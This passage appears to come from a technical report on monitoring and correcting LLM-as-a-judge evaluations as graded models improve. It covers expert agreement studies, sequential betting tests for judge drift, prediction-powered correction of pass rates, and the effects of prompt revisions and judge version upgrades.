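Ghazanfari and colleagues interpret this as the judge being harsh on bad outputs, which they consider the safer kind of bias for a safety-critical task. If the judge is harsher on bad outputs than on good ones, it will exaggerate progress. For example, a weak model might have half of its outputs in the bottom band and a quarter in each of the other two, while a strong model has half in the top band and a quarter in each of the other two. With the differences in the table, the judge would underrate the weak model by 1.05 points and the strong one by 0.79, so it would overstate the gain by about a quarter of a point.

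But most of the pattern could come from the way the team grouped the outputs. When the judge's own scores define the bands, selection alone makes the expert look more lenient in the bottom one. In the published figures, the judge's average over all 180 outputs was 3.12, so its averages in the top and bottom bands must be 2.5 to 3.2 points apart. The correlation between the judge and the expert was 0.71. If their scores were about equally spread out, random error alone would make the difference between them grow by 0.7 to 0.9 points from the top band to the bottom one, compared with the 1.04 points observed.

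The scale adds to the effect because it stops at 5, so where the judge gives at least 4, the expert can be at most one point higher. The expert also saw the judge's scores while grading, and may have changed obviously harsh scores more readily than good ones.

Comparing the individual grading criteria is more useful, because it doesn't depend on sorting outputs by the judge's overall score. The models were good at using aircraft callsigns but much worse at giving the right instruction.

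| Criterion | Judge's average | Expert's average | Difference | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Callsign handling | 4.43 | 4.86 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Operational correctness | 2.89 | 3.79 | 0.90 | 0.63 |

Where the models did well, the judge's average score was closer to the expert's, but the correlation between their scores was lower. Ghazanfari and colleagues attribute the low correlation to scores bunching at the top of the scale. Whether the judge seems to track the expert better or worse on strong work therefore depends on which measure is used. The two measures may well diverge in the same way when a whole generation of models improves.

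The models in the study also varied widely in strength, with the judge's average score ranging from 1.45 for Mixtral 8x7B, an older open model, to 3.13 for GPT-5.4. But the expert graded only 20 outputs per model, and the team chose them so that each model had the same mix of high, middling and low scores. That is a sensible way to test the judge on all kinds of output, but it overrepresents the weak models' best work and the strong models' worst, so it gives little evidence of how agreement changes from weak to strong models in normal use.

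### Close agreement with a detailed rubric

*SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of computer security, found much higher agreement. It gave 23 models a copy of the disk from a hacked server, along with alerts from a security product. Each model had to work out what the attacker had done and write a plan to repair the damage. On one server, for example, the attacker had guessed a weak password, installed software that mined cryptocurrency, and set it to restart after a reboot.

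Security experts broke the ten cases down into 280 checkpoints. At each one, a model could earn up to three detection points for finding the problem, giving enough evidence and identifying the cause, and up to two more points for planning a correct and complete fix. Three judges (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro) graded every report, and the final score was the average of their grades.

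To check the judges, the team picked 60 checkpoints at random and had one security expert grade ten attempts at each, without seeing the judges' scores. The correlation between the expert and the judges was 0.96, weighted kappa was 0.94, and the average difference was 0.15 points. The judges were slightly stricter than the expert. Wang and colleagues also report that the scores differed by at most one point on 98% of the checkpoints, but this is weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds, because a judge that gave every repair plan one point out of two would never be more than one point off.

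The expert's correlation with the average of the three judges, 0.96, is higher than one might expect from how well the judges agreed with each other. Any two judges gave the same score on 72% to 75% of checkpoints, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.87. If the judges err independently, a fourth judge of the same quality would correlate with their average at about 0.91, and a grader who made no mistakes at about 0.97. The expert's correlation is close to the second figure, which suggests that the expert was careful and that the judges' mistakes largely cancelled out. The high correlation could also come partly from combining detection and planning in one figure. The two have different maximum scores and the models did much better at detection, which by itself raises the combined correlation.

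The detailed rubric probably helped, because checking whether a report mentions a particular malicious file is easier than rating its overall quality. The air-traffic judge, which scored whole transmissions on general criteria, reached a weighted kappa of only 0.60. But the two studies also differ in the task, the number of judges and the range of quality in the sample, so the rubric may not account for all of the difference in agreement. Each study used only one expert, so neither shows how the judge's agreement compares with that of a second expert.

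*SecRespond* includes several releases from the same model families, so its data could help show whether a judge's agreement with experts declines as models improve. In the Claude Opus series, the average detection score rose from 69.5% for version 4.5 to 78.2% for 4.6 and 79.0% for 4.7. However, the paper reports expert agreement only for all models together. If the expert's 600 grades were spread evenly, each model would have about 26, and the judge's signed error for each model would have a margin of about five percentage points on detection, assuming most errors were one-point misses. Opus 4.7 beat Opus 4.6 by only about one point on the nine cases both completed, so high overall agreement can't establish whether that gain was real.

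### Newer judges

Newer judges can do things that older ones couldn't. For example, translation metrics that work without a human translation have the same difficulty as a judge with no reference answer. In 2019, the most widely tested of them, YiSi-2, correlated better with human scores than BLEU did on only two of the 15 language pairs that included English. Two years later, the version of COMET that uses no human translation picked the better system in 83.2% of the Microsoft comparisons, nearly as often as standard COMET (83.4%) and far more often than BLEU.

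*JudgeBench* showed a similar improvement for language-model judges, although only on old stored answers. Replacing an old judge may therefore restore much of the lost agreement. But in the 2025 translation results, trained metrics that had recently been among the best did worse on individual translations than much simpler metrics.

The two 2026 expert checks also used judges about as new as the best models they graded. GPT-5.5 graded GPT-5.4 and weaker models in the air-traffic study, and the three *SecRespond* judges came out around the same time as the strongest models in the benchmark. Most people would want to use a judge this way, but it means neither study shows what happens when a team keeps the same judge for two years while the models it grades improve.

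### The results side by side

| Study | Comparison | Change in agreement | Size | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kocmi and colleagues | BLEU at WMT, 2018 and 2020 | Lower | Correlation from 0.955 to 0.837 | Different systems, texts and human grading |
| Kocmi and colleagues | COMET on clear and unclear pairs, same graders | Lower on unclear pairs | 96.5% to about 70% | The human ranking of these pairs is also uncertain |
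| Freitag and colleagues | Trained metrics on translations by language models, 2024 | No major loss | Metrics "continue to perform well" | Only three language pairs |
| Lavie and colleagues | Trained and older metrics on single translations, 2025 | Trained metrics fell behind | Older metrics took the top three places | Harder texts, chosen partly with chrF |
| Clarke and Dietz | All search systems and the top 20 | Lower at the top | Tau from 0.89 to 0.51 | Systems close in quality, few queries |
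| Tan and colleagues | GPT-4o judging answers by a weaker and a stronger model | Slightly lower | 56.6% to 53.9% | Different mix of subjects and questions |
| Ghazanfari and colleagues | Outputs the judge scored low and high | Closer on high-scored outputs | Difference from 1.44 to 0.40 points | Groups based on the judge's own scores |
| Wang and colleagues | 23 models of mixed strength at one date | No comparison over time | Weighted kappa of 0.94 | One expert, one figure for all models |

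## Raising an alarm and finding out what changed

After each re-grading round, the team has to decide whether to keep trusting the judge. It should write down the limit for that decision before the experts start grading, because if it chooses the limit after seeing the results, it can always find one that the judge passes.

### Three ways to set the limit

There is no general standard for how much agreement is enough, so each team has to choose its own limit. Calderon and colleagues point out, for example, that nobody has established whether a score of 0.6 on F1, a common accuracy measure, would justify replacing people with a model.

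The simplest alarm threshold is a fixed floor, such as 80% agreement with experts. It stays the same from one round to the next, and everyone can see whether the judge has met it. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) similarly suggests a formal review when people override more than 15% of a judge's verdicts. But the override rate, like raw agreement, can look good for a judge that passes everything. A floor can also be too high for the task. If two experts agree on only 75% of outputs, a judge as accurate as they are would fail a floor of 80%.

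Another option is to raise an alarm only when agreement falls by more than a set amount from the first round, such as five points. This allows for some tasks being harder to grade than others, but it can't detect a judge that was bad from the start. Luo and Gao (2026), in *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*, describe such a case at Meta, where judges grade conversations between customers and automated business agents. The judges had been in use for over a year before anyone compared their combined verdicts with audited human grades. For failures that were the agent's own fault, Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) was −0.022, no better than guessing, although the measures for the separate components had all looked acceptable. An alarm for falls from that first figure would not have revealed the problem. J later rose to 0.55 over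 three further audits.

The team should compare every round with the first. If it compares each round with the previous one and tolerates a five-point drop each time, agreement can fall by 20 points in four rounds without triggering an alarm.

The team can also set a band around expert-expert agreement, as Netflix did, so that the judge doesn't fail just because a sample is hard for everyone. Omar and colleagues similarly let disagreement rise by at most 10%. Their allowance depends on the size of the panel, because replacing one rater in three affects agreement more than replacing one in ten. An allowance of 10% for three raters becomes 5% for six, so a team that enlarges its panel has to lower the limit.

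A band also falls when the experts get worse, so it can hide a decline in both the experts and the judge. Late in the audits at Meta, the human reviewers' labels stopped differing from the audit reference altogether. Luo and Gao treat the reviewers' accuracy from then on as unmeasurable, not perfect. A band based on those labels would have had the opposite problem, because it would have required the judge to be perfect.

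For most teams, the best alarm threshold is a fixed minimum for agreement between the judge and experts, based on the decision at stake. They still need to know how well experts agree with each other to work out why a judge has fallen below that minimum.

### From the smallest reported gain to a limit

Suppose a team wants to report any real gain of five points or more between two models. A judge with the same error rates on both models measures only J times the true gain, so the lowest acceptable value of J is:

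smallest acceptable J = 2.8 × standard error of the measured gain / smallest gain to report

The factor 2.8 corresponds to the usual 5% test with 80% power. If the judge grades 2,000 outputs from each model and passes about 80% of them, the standard error is 1.26 points, so J must be at least 0.71. With 4,000 outputs per model, a J of 0.50 is enough. Judge grades are cheap, so a team can partly make up for a mediocre judge by grading more outputs.

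More judge grades don't help if the judge's signed errors differ between the two models. A five-point difference could produce the whole reported gain. To rule this out, the team needs expert grades for both models. With 300 expert-graded outputs per model and 15% disagreement, the margin of error for this difference is about six points. Reducing it to two points would take about 2,900 outputs per model. Few teams can afford that, so most should raise the smallest gain they report instead of setting a limit they can't check.

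The team also has to decide what to do when the evidence is unclear. With a floor of 80% and a sample of 300, observed agreement must be at least 84% to show that the judge is above the floor, and at most 76% to show that it is below. Results between these values are inconclusive. Omar and colleagues pass a judge only if the data rule out a loss larger than the allowance. This is sensible for high-stakes grading, but it will fail many good judges when samples are small. If an alarm instead requires proof of failure, small samples will rarely provide it, and bad judges will stay in use.

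Grading more outputs and testing again after an unclear result invalidates an ordinary significance test.

### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

Ten independent tests at the 5% level would raise at least one false alarm in 40% of cases. When a team retests after each new output, most of the data stay the same, so the risk grows more slowly, but it still grows. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, simulates studies in which researchers look at their data up to 100 times and stop as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05. In 37.6% of these studies, the researchers found an effect that didn't exist. *Generic E-Variables for Exact Sequential k-Sample Tests that allow for Optional Stopping* (2021) reports the same problem with Fisher's exact test, which a team might use to compare agreement rates in two rounds.

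If the team plans only a few rounds, it can divide the 5% false-alarm limit among them. With five rounds, testing each at the 1% level keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. This becomes impractical when a team re-scores anchors every week or tests after every output, because each test would need very strong evidence to raise an alarm.

### Testing as a series of bets

A betting test is designed for repeated looks. The team bets play money that the gap between the judge's scores and the experts' has changed. For scores between 0 and 1, the test works like this:

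1. Calculate the usual gap, which is the average of judge score minus expert score at the first check.
2. Start with a stake of 1.
3. Before looking at the next output's scores, choose the size of the bet, using only earlier results.
4. Multiply the stake by 1 + bet × (new gap − usual gap).
5. Raise an alarm if the stake ever reaches 20. Otherwise, go back to step 3.

In this version, the team bets that the judge has become more lenient. The bet must be small enough that the stake can't become negative. In this invented example, the usual gap is 0, so the bet can be at most 1. The team starts with a bet of 0.4 and doubles it after two gaps in the expected direction.

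| Output | Bet | Judge score − expert score | Multiply by | New stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | +0.25 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.4 | +0.50 | 1.20 | 1.32 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.32 |
| 4 | 0.8 | −0.25 | 0.80 | 1.06 |
| 5 | 0.8 | +0.50 | 1.40 | 1.48 |

The stake has grown by about half, which is weak evidence. If the same five gaps kept recurring and the bet stayed at 0.8, the stake would pass 20 at the 26th output.

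The bound of 20 comes from the 5% level, since 1/0.05 = 20. If the judge hasn't changed, new gaps average out to the usual gap, so no way of betting can raise the expected stake above 1. If the stake reached 20 in more than 5% of such cases, a team that stopped betting at that moment would have an average stake above 1 (more than 5% of 20), which is impossible. The chance of ever reaching 20 is therefore at most 5%, however often the team looks. The mathematician Jean Ville published the general result in 1939. *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) calls such a stake an e-value, which it defines as a quantity that can't be negative and has an expected value of at most 1 when nothing has changed.

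To detect a harsher judge as well, the team keeps a second stake, bet in the opposite direction, and doubles the bound for both stakes to 40. Each additional criterion raises the bound in the same way.

As *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* explains, a test that is valid at every stopping point can't be more powerful at a fixed sample size than the best test designed for that size, and in practice it is less powerful. A team that grades one sample every six months and looks at the results once should use an ordinary test.

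The same method can monitor agreement on fresh outputs as the experts grade them in random order. The gap is then 1 for a disagreement and 0 for an agreement. The team should bet against the limit rather than the first round's result, which is only an estimate. If true disagreement was 18% but the first sample showed 15%, a bet against 15% would eventually raise an alarm even though nothing had changed. With a limit of 20%, the best constant bet would typically raise an alarm after about 110 outputs if true disagreement is 30%, and after about 400 if it is 25%. It takes longer in practice because nobody knows the best bet in advance.

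### A monitor for changes in the judge

Li's monitor runs two betting tests side by side to find out whether a judge's scores on a product have dropped because the product got worse or because the judge changed. One test tracks the scores of new outputs and raises an alarm when quality seems to drop. The other tracks a set of 200 anchors, which are items with stored human grades. After every fifth new output, the current judge re-scores one anchor, and the test bets on changes in the gap between the judge's score and the human grade.

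Li's rule then returns one of three verdicts:

- "None" if neither test has raised an alarm.
- "Judge" if the anchor test has raised an alarm, either first or within a set number of outputs after the other test.
- "System" if the test on new outputs has raised an alarm and the anchor test has not done so within that number.

The waiting period is necessary because a harsher judge also gives new outputs lower scores, so both tests may react to the same change.

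Li tried this on answers from an AI assistant and on summaries, about 1,500 of each, all with human grades. Each simulated stream had 1,200 outputs, and the change came after the first 300. In one experiment, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, which raised most average scores by 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another, the judge model stayed the same but had a new prompt with instructions to be strict and to choose the lower score when in doubt.

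| Result | Assistant answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Judge version change detected | 60 of 60 runs | 50 of 60 runs |
| Prompt change attributed to the judge, waiting period of 300 outputs | 110 of 120 runs | 120 of 120 runs |
| False alarms on unchanged streams, betting test | 3% | 3% |
| False alarms on unchanged streams, rolling z-test | 75% | 67% |

The rolling z-test compares the average gap in the most recent observations with the usual gap, and is repeated at the 5% level after each new observation. Li calls this standard industry practice. On the assistant answers, the test raised 16 alarms in 60 runs before the judge had changed.

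All 60 runs draw on stored scores from a single version change, so they show that the test reliably finds this change but not that it would find others. The monitor also never reported the version change as a decline in the product, but Li acknowledges that this result is partly built into the setup. The new judge was more lenient, and the test on new outputs reacts only to lower scores.

The prompt change is a harder test, since it did lower the scores. The product also got worse in half of the 120 runs. Li still counts "judge" as the correct verdict in those runs, reasoning that nobody can trust the other alarm until the judge is fixed. A team that got this verdict would still have to check its product. With a waiting period of only 50 outputs, correct verdicts on the assistant answers fell from 110 to 91.

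The number of anchors matters even more. With 50 anchors, one re-scored after every 20 outputs, the monitor found the version change in only four of 60 runs. In a simulation of a much harsher judge, this small anchor set reacted so slowly that the verdict was "system" in 48 of 60 runs, and the team would have blamed a product that hadn't changed.

The work is a single-author preprint, and its text reports 240 correct verdicts out of 240 for the summaries, while the results table has only 120 runs. The case against uncorrected repeated testing doesn't depend on this preprint, because that case follows from the mathematics and agrees with the other simulations. The detection rates need confirmation on other judges and changes.

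### What fixed anchors cannot detect

Li proves that only a change in the judge can systematically move the anchor scores, so the "judge" verdict is trustworthy. For the same reason, the anchor test can't detect when an unchanged judge fails on better outputs.

The test on new outputs doesn't fill this gap, because it relies on the judge's scores being correct. If a new model makes subtler errors that the judge misses, its scores rise or stay level and the verdict is "none". If the new model gives correct answers that the judge can't verify, its scores fall and the verdict is "system", so the team concludes that the product got worse when it improved.

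### Reading a full round

A full round shows whether the judge's scores on the anchors changed, whether agreement on the fresh sample fell, and whether the experts' new grades for old outputs changed.

| Anchors | Fresh-sample agreement | Expert re-grades | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | Stable | No change large enough to detect | Signed error for each model, in case errors cancel out |
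| Stable | Fallen | Stable | Loss of tracking, or a harder mix of outputs | Agreement within strata, and expert-expert agreement on the fresh sample |
| Stable | Fallen | Moved | Experts changed their standard, possibly with loss of tracking | Agreement between the judge and the experts' new grades on the old outputs |
| Stable | Stable | Moved | Experts changed their standard, with little effect or an offsetting one | Signed error on old and fresh outputs |
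| Moved | Fallen | Stable | Judge version change, possibly with loss of tracking | The old judge version on the fresh sample |
| Moved | Stable | Stable | Judge version change that did no harm, or that hides a loss of tracking | The old judge version on the fresh sample |
| Moved | Stable | Moved | Judge and experts changed in the same direction | Whether someone revised the criteria that both use |
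| Moved | Fallen | Moved | Several changes at once, or a fault in how outputs reach the graders | The old judge version and the old criteria, restored one at a time |

A "stable" result only means that the team found no change, and the team can detect smaller changes with an anchor set than with a fresh sample of similar size. A "moved" or "fallen" result can also occur by chance. If each of the three tests has a 5% false-positive rate, about one in seven rounds with no real change will still show at least one.

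When the anchors are stable but the experts' standard has changed, the next check can use data already collected in that round. Suppose agreement on fresh outputs has fallen by ten points. If the judge's agreement with the experts' new grades on old outputs has also fallen by ten points, the new standard is enough to explain the fall. If it has fallen by only three, the new outputs account for most of the fall.

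It also matters whether one expert's scoring has changed or the whole panel's has. Exam programs check this by mixing responses with known expert scores into each rater's normal work. According to the Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring*, raters who miss a threshold set in advance may need retraining, and the program may re-score their work or dismiss them. If the whole panel's scoring has changed, the criteria are more likely to be the cause.

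Luo and Gao also treat an alarm as a reason to examine both the judge and the human graders. After two such investigations at Meta, the review process caught 80% of real problems on one product, up from 58%, and 81% on another, up from 24%. These results show how much can be wrong with the human grading, though the investigations were not controlled experiments.

### One case worked through

In an invented example, a judge passes or fails answers to tax questions. In the first round, it agrees with the experts on 255 of 300 answers, or 85%. The team sets a floor of 80%. When a new model appears, the team holds another round.

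The judge reverses six of its old verdicts on the 280 anchors, three in each direction, so its verdicts on them are stable. The experts re-grade 160 old answers and change 19 grades, ten from pass to fail and nine from fail to pass, so their standard is stable too. But on 300 fresh answers, the judge agrees with the experts on only 222, or 74%. Agreement has fallen by 11 points, with a margin of error of about six, so chance is unlikely to explain the fall. This pattern matches the second row of the table.

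The team first checks whether the mix of questions has become harder. It groups the answers by whether the judge can solve the question itself.

| Judge can solve the question | Agreement, first round | Agreement, new round |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 189 of 210 (90%) | 178 of 200 (89%) |
| No | 66 of 90 (73%) | 44 of 100 (44%) |

The new sample has slightly more questions that the judge can't solve, but this explains only about half a point of the fall. Almost all the rest comes from the judge agreeing with experts less often on those questions. The experts still agree with each other on them about as often as before (84% in the first round, 83% now), so they aren't finding the new answers harder to grade.

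In 44 of the 56 disagreements on questions the judge can't solve, the judge failed an answer that the experts had passed, so it seems to be rejecting correct answers that it can't verify. To test this, the team can give the judge expert solutions to these questions and have it grade the same 100 answers again.

Over the whole sample, the experts accept 84% of the new model's answers, up from 78% for the older models, while the judge accepts 74%, down from 77%. Without the fresh expert grades, the team would have concluded that the new model was worse.

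## Repairing, replacing or withdrawing the judge

The tax judge in the last example can't stay in use unchanged because it rejects many correct answers from the new model. The team has four options, and which ones can help depends mostly on what caused the alarm.

| Option | When it fits | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the scores statistically | The team needs a model's average score and has expert grades for that model | Single verdicts stay wrong |
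| Revise the prompt or rubric | The judge applies the wrong standard, for example by rewarding style | The judge still can't check answers beyond its ability |
| Change the judge | Another judge does better on the same fresh sample | New scores don't match the old ones |
| Return to expert grading | The judge's verdicts carry little information, or mistakes are very costly | Grading is slow and expensive |

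### Correcting the average

Suppose the team wants to know what share of the new model's answers is correct. The judge has graded 5,000 answers that no expert has seen, and passed 73% of them. On the 300 answers that both graded, the judge passed 74% and the experts passed 84%, so the judge is about ten points too strict on this model. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, describe the standard way to use this information, which statisticians call prediction-powered inference:

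corrected pass rate = judge's pass rate on the other outputs + (experts' pass rate − judge's pass rate on the expert-graded outputs)

This gives 73% + (84% − 74%) = 83%. The estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, as long as the 300 answers are a random sample of the new model's answers.

It may still be imprecise. If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, the margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(variance of (expert verdict − judge verdict) / expert-graded outputs + variance of judge verdicts / other outputs)

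The judge and the experts disagreed on 78 of the 300 answers. The judge failed 54 that the experts passed, and passed 24 that the experts failed. The first variance is therefore 0.25, and the margin is 5.8 points. If the team had used only the 300 expert grades, its estimate would have been 84% with a margin of 4.1 points, so adding the 5,000 judge grades made the estimate less precise.

The remedy is to average the corrected estimate with the one from expert grades alone, using a weight that depends on how closely the judge's verdicts correlate with the experts'. With the best weight, the average is never less precise than the expert grades alone. Here the corrected estimate gets a weight of only 0.19, and the margin of error shrinks from 4.1 to 4.0 points. The 5,000 judge grades add as much precision as about 17 more expert grades would. In the first round, when the judge agreed with the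 experts on 85% of answers, the same number would have added as much as about 130 expert grades.

### Why an old correction doesn't carry over

Reusing the correction from an earlier round saves expert time, but that correction may not suit the new model. In the first round, the experts passed 78% of the older models' answers and the judge passed 77%, so the correction was to add one point. Adding one point to the judge's pass rate for the new model gives 74%.

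Reusing the judge's error rates is no safer. In the first round, its sensitivity was 90% and its specificity 68%. The team could turn the earlier formula for the judge's pass rate around:

estimated base rate = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This gives 71%, with a margin of error of only about two points if the team treats the old error rates as exact. The new model scores 84% on the expert grades, so the team would confidently report that it is worse than its predecessors when it is better.

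Shen and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If an estimate relies on fixed error rates that are slightly wrong, more data reduces its variance but does not remove the bias. The rarer the graded model's failures, the more of that bias comes from a wrong figure for how often the judge rejects good outputs. At a failure rate of 16%, a small mistake in that figure biases the estimate about five times as much as an equal mistake in the share of bad outputs the judge catches. In the tax example, the judge's rate of rejecting good answers rose from 10% to 21%.

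Dorner and colleagues also conclude that the judge's bias needs a new estimate for each graded model, because it can differ greatly between models. This applies even to an unbiased judge, since only expert grades can show that its bias is zero. Shen and colleagues list methods for transferring error rates between tasks as future work.

### A limit on how many expert grades a judge can save

If every new model needs its own expert grades, the remaining question is how many of them the judge can save. Dorner and colleagues prove that the answer is at most half when these conditions hold:

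- The experts and the judge both give pass or fail verdicts.
- The team picks the outputs for expert grading at random.
- The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average.
- The judge agrees with the experts on at least half of the outputs, but no more often than the graded model is right.

The last condition means that the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades. A team can check this condition with figures it already has. The tax judge agrees with the experts on 74% of the new model's answers, and the experts pass 84% of them, so the limit applies. It did not apply in the first round, when agreement was 85% and the experts passed 78%. Any judge eventually reaches this point if the graded models keep improving on the same tasks and its agreement with the experts doesn't rise as well.

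The proof has two steps. The first uses the Cramér–Rao bound, a general result about how precise an unbiased estimate can be, given the information in the data. Three unknown numbers describe the situation: the base rate, the judge's sensitivity and its specificity. Dorner and colleagues calculate how much the expert and judge grades together reveal about the base rate. The best possible precision turns out to be exactly that of the weighted correction above, so no cleverer unbiased method can beat it. With unlimited judge grades, its value is:

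equivalent number of expert grades = actual number / (1 − correlation²)

The second step shows that the squared correlation between judge and expert verdicts can't exceed one half under the last condition. The proof works through all possible combinations of the three numbers. In the case most favorable to the judge, it catches every wrong answer and its only mistakes are rejections of correct ones. Suppose a model gets 95 of 100 answers right and the judge agrees with the experts on 95. The judge then rejects five wrong answers and five correct ones, so a rejected answer is as likely to be correct as wrong. The squared correlation is 0.47, and 100 expert grades are worth 190. As the model's accuracy and the judge's agreement with the experts both approach 100%, the value of those 100 grades approaches 200 but never passes it.

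A judge that is better than the graded model can save more. If it makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit on the saving rises from twofold to fourfold. This may well happen when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when a team has enough data to train a specialized judge.

In practice, correcting a judge with expert grades usually reduces the number of expert grades needed by less than the limit allows. Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest possible reduction for several judges on MMLU, using each judge's own answers in place of the answer key. The reduction was less than half, and often far less, except when leading models of 2024 graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. With GPT-4 as judge on MT-Bench, it came close to half for some models but never reached it. Earlier studies of such corrections found that they rarely reduced the number by more than a third.

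Dividing the outputs into strata hardly changed this. The value stayed below double in all 57 MMLU subjects when GPT-4 graded two stronger models, but exceeded double in six when Claude graded the weaker GPT-4. Using the probability that the judge gave to each answer, instead of a pass or fail, helped consistently but not enough to exceed the limit for a stronger model.

The theorem doesn't cover methods that accept some bias. Shen and colleagues estimate the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, but keep the error rates within ranges that the current human grades make plausible. This rules out extreme values when there are few human grades. The method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with unbiased methods, and grouping outputs by the judge's confidence brought further gains. But in the main tests the judges were much larger than the models they graded,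 such as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters grading one with 7 billion. The tests therefore provide little evidence about how the method performs when the judge has fallen behind the models it grades.

All these corrections apply to averages. Knowing that the judge wrongly rejects exactly 21% of good answers doesn't show which answers it got wrong, so the corrections can't help someone who needs to know whether a particular piece of tax advice is safe to use.

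### Revising the prompt or rubric

To improve individual verdicts, the team has to change how the judge grades. If the coded disagreements show that the judge rewards confident wording or applies an outdated standard, clearer instructions may be enough, but they can't supply missing knowledge. For the tax judge, the most promising revision is to add expert solutions to the prompt, which closed most of the gap in the experiments by Krumdick and colleagues. Experts write each solution once, and the judge can use it for every later model.

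Kleinkop and colleagues tested whether repeated automatic revision can keep a judge's grades close to human grades. They used 600 German and English conversations with shopping chatbots. People had rated the chatbots' replies from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalization, and the average of the three ratings served as the reference. The judges, GPT-5.4-nano and a compressed version of Gemma 4, each graded streams of 500 replies. After replies 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417, software used the human ratings collected so far to revise the judge's prompt. Some methods rewrote the instructions or the rubric, and others added rules or chose better examples.

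The mix of human scores in the stream changed abruptly after reply 214. For one of the three kinds of stream, the table shows how much lower the judge's average error was than with the original prompt.

| Judge and method | Before the change | Just after it | After the next revision | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano, new rubric | 58.0% | −12.1% | 10.8% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, new instructions, then examples | 50.6% | 20.5% | 25.9% | 27.0% |
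| Gemma 4, added rules and examples | 58.7% | 31.3% | 45.8% | 51.0% |
| Gemma 4, chosen examples | 39.7% | 39.5% | 33.8% | 32.1% |

Rewriting the rubric for the GPT judge more than halved its error at first, but once the mix of scores changed, the judge did worse than it would have with the original prompt. The rubric had probably become too specialized to the earlier mix, though Kleinkop and colleagues don't claim to have shown this. By the end, all 12 combinations of judge and method again beat the original prompt, but most by less than before.

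Kleinkop and colleagues also tried revising the prompt whenever the recent average error reached a set limit. They tested two methods with the GPT judge on the same kind of stream, and seven of the eight settings did as well as the fixed schedule or better. The best setting averaged the error over the latest 20 ratings and used a limit of 0.4 points. Compared with the schedule, it reduced the overall error from 0.53 to 0.47 for the rubric method, and from 0.55 or 0.59 (the published tables disagree) to 0.49 for the method that rewrites instructions. Even with this setting, the judge's error averaged nearly 0.5, so the limit of 0.4 probably triggered revisions almost as fast as new ratings allowed. The gain may therefore come from revising more often rather than from detecting the change in time.

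In these experiments, a reliable human rating arrived immediately after every verdict, while a team that holds a grading round every six months has only a few hundred grades to work with. The mix of scores also changed, but the chatbots didn't become more capable. The experiments therefore show that revision can restore part of a judge's accuracy when good grades are plentiful, but they don't show whether it works against the subtler errors of a stronger model.

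Any revision creates a new version of the judge, and fixing known mistakes can break cases it used to get right. The team should write the new prompt using some of the expert-graded outputs, test it on the others, and then re-score the anchor set. If the new prompt agrees with the experts only as often as the old one on the test outputs, the team has probably just fitted it to the examples it looked at.

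### Replacing the judge with a newer version

Upgrading to the next version of the same judge model looks like the easiest repair. Zhang and Yang show why a team should test the new version first. They distinguish three ways in which it can fail to continue the old one's measurements:

- The scale shifts. The new judge is stricter or more lenient by a similar amount on all outputs, but ranks them in the same order.
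- The order changes. The new judge weighs the criteria differently, so some outputs that used to rank below others now rank above them.
- The judge loses resolution. It gives most outputs the same score and can hardly distinguish good from bad.

Zhang and Yang registered their main tests before collecting the scores. These are the results for the three judges on the main pool of research proposals:

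| New version | Average change in score (standard deviations) | Share of the top 30% that changed | Tied pairs | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 higher | 37% | 18% | Shifted scale |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 lower, possibly by chance | 39% | 26% | Changed order |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 higher | 59% | 86% | Lost resolution |

Gemma's average score changed little between versions, but the new version scored the weakest third of proposals 0.80 standard deviations lower than the old one did and the strongest third 0.43 higher. A team that checked only the average would have missed how much the gap between scores for weak and strong proposals had widened.

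Mistral 3.2 still found more defects in flawed proposals than in sound ones, but its scores no longer reflected this difference. Rewording the prompt restored part of the spread in its scores. The same model version worked normally on a set of code reviews, so a judge that passes a test in one field can still fail in another.

The remedy depends on the failure. For a shifted scale, Zhang and Yang recommend recalibration, or converting scores with a formula fitted to outputs that both the old and new judges have graded. If the new judge ranks outputs in a different order, no such formula can help, because two outputs with the same old score may need different new ones. The team then has to re-score the old outputs with the new judge or keep the old judge. A judge that has lost resolution should not be put into use.

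Recalibration is of limited use even for a shifted scale. A formula fitted to 24 anchors overcorrected for Qwen, leaving a slightly larger gap than before. When Zhang and Yang fitted it to 80 randomly chosen proposals, it typically removed about 80% of Qwen's average shift but only a quarter of Gemma's. For both families, it accounted for less than 8% of the variation in the differences between versions on individual proposals. Recalibration can therefore make two averages comparable without making individual scores comparable.

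To find out which failure a new version has, Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 judge calls on anchors from the team's own field. The anchors include clean and clearly flawed outputs. The audit asks three questions in order:

| Question | Warning sign | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Has the judge lost resolution? | More than half of the scores are identical, or clean and flawed anchors differ by less than 0.30 standard deviations | Don't use the new judge |
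| Has the order changed? | The two versions' rankings agree less than two runs of either version do | Re-score old outputs, or keep the old judge |
| Has only the scale shifted? | More than 10% of outputs cross the pass mark | Recalibrate on the anchors |

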